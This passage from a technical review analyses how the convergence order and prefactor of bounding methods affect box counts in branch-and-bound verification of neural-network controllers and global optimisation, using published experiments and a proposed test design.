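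The condition depends on the smallest slope, so a single input that hardly affects the output can make s tiny and the cluster large. A Lipschitz bound cannot meet the one-box condition, because its guaranteed prefactor is √n/2 times the Lipschitz constant and s is never larger than that constant.

If the minimum lies on a face of the box but not at a corner, some inputs can both increase and decrease. Along those inputs, f has zero slope at the minimum and grows only quadratically. With k such inputs, the region near the minimum is about √ε wide in k directions and about ε wide in the others. A first-order method therefore needs on the order of (1/ε)^(k/2) boxes.

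For this case Kannan and Barton require that f grow at least quadratically towards all nearby feasible points. A second-order bound then makes the count independent of ε. If the gradient at the minimum is nonzero, they replace the exponent n with n − 1 for methods of order above one. The region is then a thin slab, much thinner than a single box when ε is small.

Constraints can also create clusters outside the feasible region, which matters for neuron splitting because each split adds a constraint. Kannan and Barton give the example of minimising x between −1 and 1 subject to x² ≤ 0, where only x = 0 is feasible. An interval at distance t to the left of zero has lower objective values than the true minimum. Unless t is below ε, the search can discard this interval only by proving that x² is positive on it. If the relaxation of x² has an error equal to the interval's width, that width must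 be below about t², and covering the range from t = ε to t = 1 takes about 1/ε intervals. With a second-order relaxation, the width can be proportional to t, and the number of intervals grows only like log(1/ε).

### The margin replaces the tolerance

A verifier that only has to prove f < c can stop dividing a box as soon as the box's upper bound is below c. Let m = c − max f be the margin. On a box that contains the peak, the overshoot K·w^β has to be less than m, so m replaces ε in all the counts above.

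Away from the peak there is more room. Near a point x, a box passes once its width is below about ((c − f(x))/K)^(1/β). Each box of width w covers a volume of w^n, so the total number of boxes is roughly

∫ (K/(c − f(x)))^(n/β) dx,

where the integral runs over the whole input box.

Continuous amortization, a technique that *Plantinga-Vegter algorithm takes average polynomial time* (2019) credits to Burr, Krahmer and Yap, makes this kind of count rigorous. Let b(x) be a lower bound on the volume of any box that contains x and fails the test. If the search halves every side at once, each final box came from a failed box 2^n times as large. At every point of the final box, b is therefore at most 2^n times the box's volume, so the integral of 1/b over the box is at least 1/2^n. Summing over all the final boxes shows that their number is at most 2^n times the integral of 1/b over the region.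 *Condition Numbers for the Cube. I* (2020) uses a bound of this form to analyse an algorithm that approximates curves and surfaces by dividing boxes.

The formula with c − f(x) is less exact, because a box must pass at the point where f is largest in it, not only at x. For a smooth peak inside the region, this changes only the constants at orders one and two. At order three, the permitted boxes near the peak are wide enough to contain it, so the formula can underestimate the number of boxes.

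Around a peak with positive curvature in every direction, the first-order integral grows like (1/m)^(n/2) as the margin m shrinks. The second-order integral grows only like log(1/m), which matches the fixed number of boxes per round of halving.

For methods that use only a Lipschitz constant L and function values, Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, prove that the integral is close to the best possible. They study how many evaluations are needed to find a maximum and certify that it is accurate to within ε. The answer is nearly proportional to

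∫ dx / (max f − f(x) + ε)^n.

A simple branch-and-bound algorithm, much like *ReachLipBnB*, needs at most a constant times this number. No certified method can do better by more than a constant and a logarithmic factor, even if its designer knows f. Hansen and colleagues proved the upper bound for one input in 1991 and left the case of several inputs open.

The lower bound holds for each function separately, unlike Nesterov's, which concerns the worst function. It applies when L is strictly larger than the true Lipschitz constant, and it weakens as the two approach each other. If they are equal, a certificate can need very few evaluations. For example, L·‖x‖ on the unit ball needs only two. The value 0 at the centre shows that the maximum is at most L, and any point on the surface attains it.

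A constant function needs the most evaluations, because the gap max f − f(x) is zero everywhere. One evaluation finds its maximum, but certifying it takes about (L/ε)^n evaluations, as many as a full grid. For the same reason, a network whose output stays just below the threshold over the whole region is harder for such a method to verify than one whose output approaches the threshold at a single point.

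For the running example, the table shows how the margin affects the number of intervals needed to prove f < c on [−2, 2], where the maximum of f is 0.9242. The Lipschitz bound has order one and uses L = 0.66. The curvature bound, U₁, has order two and uses L₁ = 1.454. In the last two columns, the search halves every interval that fails.

| Threshold c | Margin | Lipschitz bound, equal intervals | Lipschitz bound, halving | Curvature bound, halving |
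|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.08 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.076 | 18 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.93 | 0.0058 | 229 | 24 | 10 |
| 0.925 | 0.00077 | 1,724 | 64 | 14 |

With a threshold of 2 or 1, the convergence order does not affect the number of intervals in an adaptive search. Lowering the threshold from 0.93 to 0.925 reduces the margin by a factor of 7.5. The number of equal intervals needed grows by the same factor, while the adaptive first-order search needs 2.7 times as many intervals, which is the square root of 7.5. The second-order search adds only two intervals on each side of the peak. With six inputs, the same reduction in margin would multiply the number of boxes in the first-order cluster by about 430.

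## What experiments measured

Experiments on convergence come in two designs. In one, the experimenter shrinks a box and measures the error of the bound at each width, and the slope on a log-log plot estimates the convergence order. In the other, a program runs a complete search to a set tolerance and reports how many boxes it bounded, usually called branches or nodes. Branch counts are a closer measure of the work verification takes, but they depend on much more than the convergence order.

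### Error against box width

In Bompadre and Mitsos's plots for three small functions, interval bounds had slope one and McCormick relaxations had slope two, as the theorems predict. αBB relaxations sometimes had a slope above two when the program recomputed α for each box.

A slope above two is consistent with the ceiling for smooth functions, because the ceiling applies to a whole region, while a plot shows only one sequence of boxes converging to one point.

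In the running example, the measured convergence order depends on where the boxes are placed. On boxes centred at the peak, HiTAB's bound U₂ overshoots by 0.00044 at width 0.2 and by 0.000056 at width 0.1, a slope of three on a log-log plot. On [0, 0.2] and [0, 0.1], it overshoots by 0.0076 and 0.0019, a slope of two. An experiment that used only boxes centred at the peak would therefore measure order three, although the bound's order is two.

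Loose constants can also make the convergence order look higher than it is. If the bound on the third derivative were 100 times too large, the overshoot of U₂ on boxes [0, w] would be about 0.18w² + 5.6w³. The measured slope would be 2.8 between widths 0.2 and 0.1, and 2.2 between 0.01 and 0.005. The cubic term is larger than the quadratic one until the boxes are narrower than about 0.03, so wider boxes give a slope closer to 3.

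### Branch counts for the quadrotor controller

Entesari and Fazlyab counted branches for their six-input quadrotor controller. They used a CPU to bound the set of reachable states over ten time steps of 0.1 seconds, and compared HiTAB with the gradient-based bound of Sharifi and Fazlyab. The table gives averages over ten runs, and its last column is the run time divided by the number of branches.

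| Tolerance | Bound | Branches | Run time | Time per branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−2 | Gradient-based | 908,000 | 320 s | 0.35 ms |
| 10^−2 | HiTAB | 119,700 | 109 s | 0.91 ms |
| 10^−3 | Gradient-based | 1,613,000 | 555 s | 0.34 ms |
| 10^−3 | HiTAB | 434,800 | 531 s | 1.22 ms |

The standard deviations are between 4% and 11% of these averages, so the differences in the number of branches are real. At the tighter tolerance, HiTAB used 73% fewer branches, but each took about 3.6 times as long, so it saved almost no time. That difference in run time is smaller than the spread between runs.

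Tightening the tolerance tenfold multiplied the branches by 1.8 for the gradient-based bound and by 3.6 for HiTAB. With six inputs, an even grid would grow by a factor of 10^(6/β), where β is the convergence order. That factor is a million at order one, 1,000 at order two and 100 at order three. The measured factors would require orders of about 24 and 11. No bound here has such an order, so the even-grid formula must not describe the search in this regime.

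HiTAB's advantage over the gradient-based bound also shrank as the tolerance tightened, with the ratio between their box counts falling from 7.6 to 3.7. If HiTAB converged with order three and the gradient-based bound with order two, the ratio should have grown, by a factor of ten on an even grid. The calculation that both bounds have order two in general explains why the ratio didn't grow, but not why it halved.

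The small growth of both counts is easier to explain. The function to maximise is a linear function of the aircraft's state plus a weighted sum of the network's outputs, and within one time step the network affects only the velocities. This function is probably monotone in several of its inputs, so its maximum would lie on the edge of the box. Clusters at a corner need not grow at all as the tolerance tightens, even at convergence order one.

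One possible reason for the shrinking advantage is that both methods need extra branches when the maximum is at a corner. The search has to keep dividing until a box centre comes close enough to the maximum, however good the upper bound is. Adding the same number of branches to both counts moves their ratio towards one. This can explain only part of the change, though, because HiTAB's count rose by 315,000 and the other method's by 705,000.

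The constants may also matter, because the competing bound uses local curvature constants. If the program recomputes them for each box, they improve as the boxes shrink, while HiTAB's stay the same.

The tolerance also changes the problems being solved, because each step starts from the set computed in the previous one. A tighter tolerance makes each search more demanding but passes on a smaller set, which takes fewer branches to analyse. The balance between these effects may differ between the two methods.

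Finally, the boxes may be too wide for convergence order to show in the branch counts. Entesari and Fazlyab enclose each reachable set in a rotated rectangle, which has 12 faces in six dimensions. With one maximisation problem per face, ten steps would require 120 problems. If the counts cover all of them, HiTAB used about 1,000 branches per problem at the loose tolerance and 3,600 at the tight one. Halving every side of a six-dimensional box twice gives 4,096 boxes, more than either count. An adaptive search can still reach narrow boxes near the maximum, but it must spend many of its branches on wide ones.

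If the same factors held for another tenfold tightening of the tolerance, HiTAB would need about 2,600 seconds and the gradient-based bound about 960 seconds. Two tolerances are too few to tell whether the factors would hold.

### Lyapunov functions for six control systems

Wei and colleagues report times rather than box counts, but they compare different bounds within one search program. For each system, they check the Lyapunov function V for positivity, decrease and inclusion. Inclusion means that one of V's level sets contains a given ball around the resting state. The tolerance is 10^−6 throughout. The table shows average times on an NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card for networks with one hidden layer.

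| System | Inputs | Condition | Lipschitz bound only | With derivative bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | Positivity | 0.16 s | 0.31 s |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | Decrease | 0.17 s | 0.71 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | Positivity | over 4 h | 0.35 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | Decrease | over 4 h | 13 s |
| Robot arm | 8 | Positivity | over 12 h | 9.1 s |
| Robot arm | 8 | Decrease | over 12 h | 9.5 h |
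| Robot arm | 8 | Inclusion | 5.0 h | 7.7 s |

Computing the derivatives takes more time than it saves with two inputs, but with four it speeds up the positivity check by a factor of at least 40,000. This is the best evidence so far that raising the convergence order from one to two makes verification faster in higher dimensions, because both columns use the same search program, network and machine.

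The decrease condition complicates that reading. The controller is a ReLU network with clipped outputs, so the function to verify has kinks. Wei and colleagues expand its smooth parts but bound the change in the controller's output by a Lipschitz constant times half the diagonal of the box. This term shrinks only in proportion to the box's width, so the whole bound generally has order one. The time on the cart still fell from over four hours to 13 seconds. Most of that gain must come from better constants, because the first-order term contains the gradient of V at the centre of each box, whereas the pure Lipschitz bound uses one worst-case constant for the whole region. Tighter bounds on V may also help the search discard boxes outside the level set earlier.

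Verification time grew much faster for the decrease condition than for positivity. With derivative bounds, checking positivity took 0.35, 0.79 and 9.1 seconds for the systems with four, six and eight inputs (the six-input system is a quadrotor that moves in a plane). Checking decrease took 13 seconds, 8.4 minutes and 9.5 hours. A lower convergence order would produce this pattern. But the systems also differ in their dynamics, regions and controllers, and the program used extra local bounds on the derivatives for the robot arm, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of dimension.

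Wei and colleagues also ran two existing tools. One of them, dReal, is a solver for logical formulas over the real numbers that uses no derivatives and runs only on a CPU. It checked the pendulum's positivity condition in 0.06 seconds with one hidden layer and 55 seconds with two, but took more than an hour with three. The new program took at most 0.05 seconds in each case on the same processor, an Intel Core i9-13900K, so the graphics card doesn't explain the difference. The card does help on larger problems, where it cut the robot arm's positivity check from 153 seconds to nine.

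α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier built on CROWN's linear bounds, is a closer match. Its bounds also have order two on tanh networks, and it also runs on the graphics card. For positivity with one hidden layer, it took 2.6 seconds on the cart, 14 on the quadrotor and 11 on the robot arm, which is 7, 18 and 1.2 times as long as the new program. These ratios follow no trend with dimension, as one would expect if the two methods differ in constants and implementation but not in order. Wei and colleagues had to simplify the regions for α,β-CROWN, in a way that made its task easier. On the decrease condition it returned a result only for the pendulum and failed with numerical or internal errors on the other systems.

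Wei and colleagues also trained networks with different Lipschitz bounds and verified each at the same tolerance. Doubling the Lipschitz bound from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the guaranteed curvature bound by 2.8, which multiplies the worst-case box count by 23 for the quadrotor and 64 for the robot arm. On the CPU, the positivity check took 1.3 times as long in both cases. The retrained networks are different functions, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the Lipschitz bound, but the worst-case formula is clearly a poor guide to these run times.

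The formula's absolute numbers are even further off. For the robot arm's positivity condition, it allows about 10^31 boxes at a tolerance of 10^−6, but the graphics card finished in nine seconds. The theorem behind the formula assumes that the search never stops early, but the actual search stops as soon as every remaining lower bound is at least zero. Except near the resting state, V is usually far enough above zero for wide boxes to pass.

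### The cubic underestimator on 130 problems

Kumar and Bajaj compared their cubic underestimator with αBB and with an older edge-concave method that subtracts a quadratic from the function. They tested all three on 130 problems with up to 20 variables, using the same search program, a tolerance of 10^−4 and a limit of 1,999 nodes. The cubic method solved 87% of the problems, αBB 81% and the older method 73%. Within 1,000 seconds on an Intel Core i7-12700 machine, the shares were 81%, 76% and 59%. αBB solved the most problems when the node limit was small.

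These figures are not clear support for a higher convergence order, because the cubic method's lower bounds can be invalid around a typical interior minimum, and this error can end the search early. For x² on [−1, 1], the method computes a "lower bound" of 0.9, while a local search immediately finds the true minimum of 0. The gap is then negative, which satisfies the stopping test, so the program counts the problem as solved after one box. The answer is correct but unproven. The error may therefore make both the node counts and the share of solved problems look better than they should. It is unknown how many of the 130 results are affected.

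The comparison between αBB and the older edge-concave method does not have this problem. Both give valid bounds of order two, yet αBB solved about ten more problems. This is probably because the function is already convex near a minimum, so αBB can drop its quadratic term there. The edge-concave method has to subtract enough to cancel the positive curvature, which leaves a larger prefactor where small boxes accumulate.

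The node limit restricts what can be inferred about convergence order from any of these results. It allows 1,000 divisions, but halving every side of a 20-dimensional box once produces about a million boxes. A method that solves such a problem within the limit therefore works mostly on wide boxes.

### Changing the splits while keeping the bounds

Several experiments keep the same type of bound and change how the search divides the problem. GenBaB's increase from 28 proved cases to 58 shows that splitting smooth neurons helps. It doesn't measure how fast the error shrinks, and the number of cases solved within a time limit depends on speed as well as how tight the bounds are.

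*Closing the Loop* verifies controllers over many time steps and compares splitting only the set of initial states with also splitting the states at later steps. With 96 subproblems for each method, splitting later states as well made the volume of the final set 1.4 times smaller for a wheeled vehicle with four state variables and 1.7 times smaller for an attitude controller with six. Both reductions correspond to sides about 8% shorter. The runs took 25% and 15% longer, respectively. Splitting only the initial states could have used that extra time for more subproblems, so the results favour splitting later states for a given number of subproblems but don't show that it is better for a given running time.

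The same paper also compares relaxations of the vehicle's dynamics without splitting. Relaxing each elementary operation separately gave a set 3.3 times smaller than relaxing the whole expression at once, but took seven times as long. Because the comparison used only one box size, it does not measure convergence order.

Zhou and colleagues found larger differences when they added clipping to α,β-CROWN. On lsnc, a benchmark from the annual verification competition, the number of subproblems fell from 142 million to 5.3 million, and both versions verified the same 40 properties. Both versions follow the same rules for the underlying linear bounds, so the number of subproblems fell by a factor of 27 without any change in the activation relaxations. The run time fell by only 27%. On another benchmark, nn4sys, clipping halved the number of subproblems but increased the time from 1,581 to 2,846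 seconds.

On a hard stability problem for a quadrotor, α,β-CROWN without clipping failed to finish in three days. With clipping of only the input box, it finished in 58 hours and used 2.6 billion subproblems. Tightening the intermediate bounds as well reduced this to 22 hours and 1.1 billion subproblems. Zhou and colleagues also tested neuron splitting on vision transformers, which contain smooth nonlinearities. There, clipping raised the share of cases verified from 59% to 61% and halved the average time per verified case.

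### An experiment that would separate order from prefactor

A branch count depends on the convergence order, the prefactor, the splitting rule, the location of the maximum and the quality of the best value found so far. To separate their effects, an experiment has to vary one factor at a time, and few do. Kearfott and Du varied the box width over several powers of ten, but only in one dimension. Entesari and Fazlyab used two tolerances and one dimension. Wei and colleagues covered several dimensions at one tolerance, but used a different system for each dimension.

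A suitable test function is a sum of n copies of the running example f:

F(x) = f(a₁·(x − p)) + … + f(aₙ·(x − p)).

Here the aᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors that do not line up with the axes, and p is a random point inside the box. F is a network with one hidden layer of 2n tanh neurons. Its maximum is at p, where the curvature is 1.454 in every direction. The best curvature bound L₁ is also 1.454. Both values are the same for every n, so the experimenter can change the number of inputs without changing the shape of the peak or the curvature constant.

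The runs should use one program with three bounds: the Lipschitz bound (convergence order one), the curvature bound U₁ (order two), and the second-order Taylor bound with its quadratic part maximised exactly (order three). Every run should split boxes by halving their longest side and start with the true maximum as the best known value. The tolerance should range over at least four powers of ten, and the results should be averaged over many choices of p so that the peak is not always at the corner of a box.

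The program can change the prefactor alone by adding 3K·w^β to every upper bound, where K is the guaranteed prefactor. Each bound stays valid and keeps its convergence order, but the guaranteed prefactor rises from K to 4K.

The theory of clusters predicts that dividing the tolerance by 100 should multiply the number of boxes remaining near the peak by about 10^n at order one and leave it roughly constant at order two. Quadrupling the prefactor should multiply the number by up to about 4^n at order one and 2^n at order two. With six inputs, those factors are 4,096 and 64. First-order runs soon require too much computation, so they would have to stay at two or three inputs or at loose tolerances.

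The program should also record the width of every box it discards and the error of its bound on that box. This would show whether the search reaches widths at which the log-log slope settles to the convergence order. Separate runs, one with another splitting rule and one with p moved to a corner of the box, would measure the effect of each change.

The quadrotor result needs a smaller experiment to explain why HiTAB's advantage shrinks. It should fix one box of starting states and one time step, use five or six tolerances, and report each direction separately. If the advantage stops shrinking when both methods start from the value that a local search finds, poor centre values caused the decline. If it stops shrinking only when the gradient-based bound must keep its initial constants, the local constants caused the decline.
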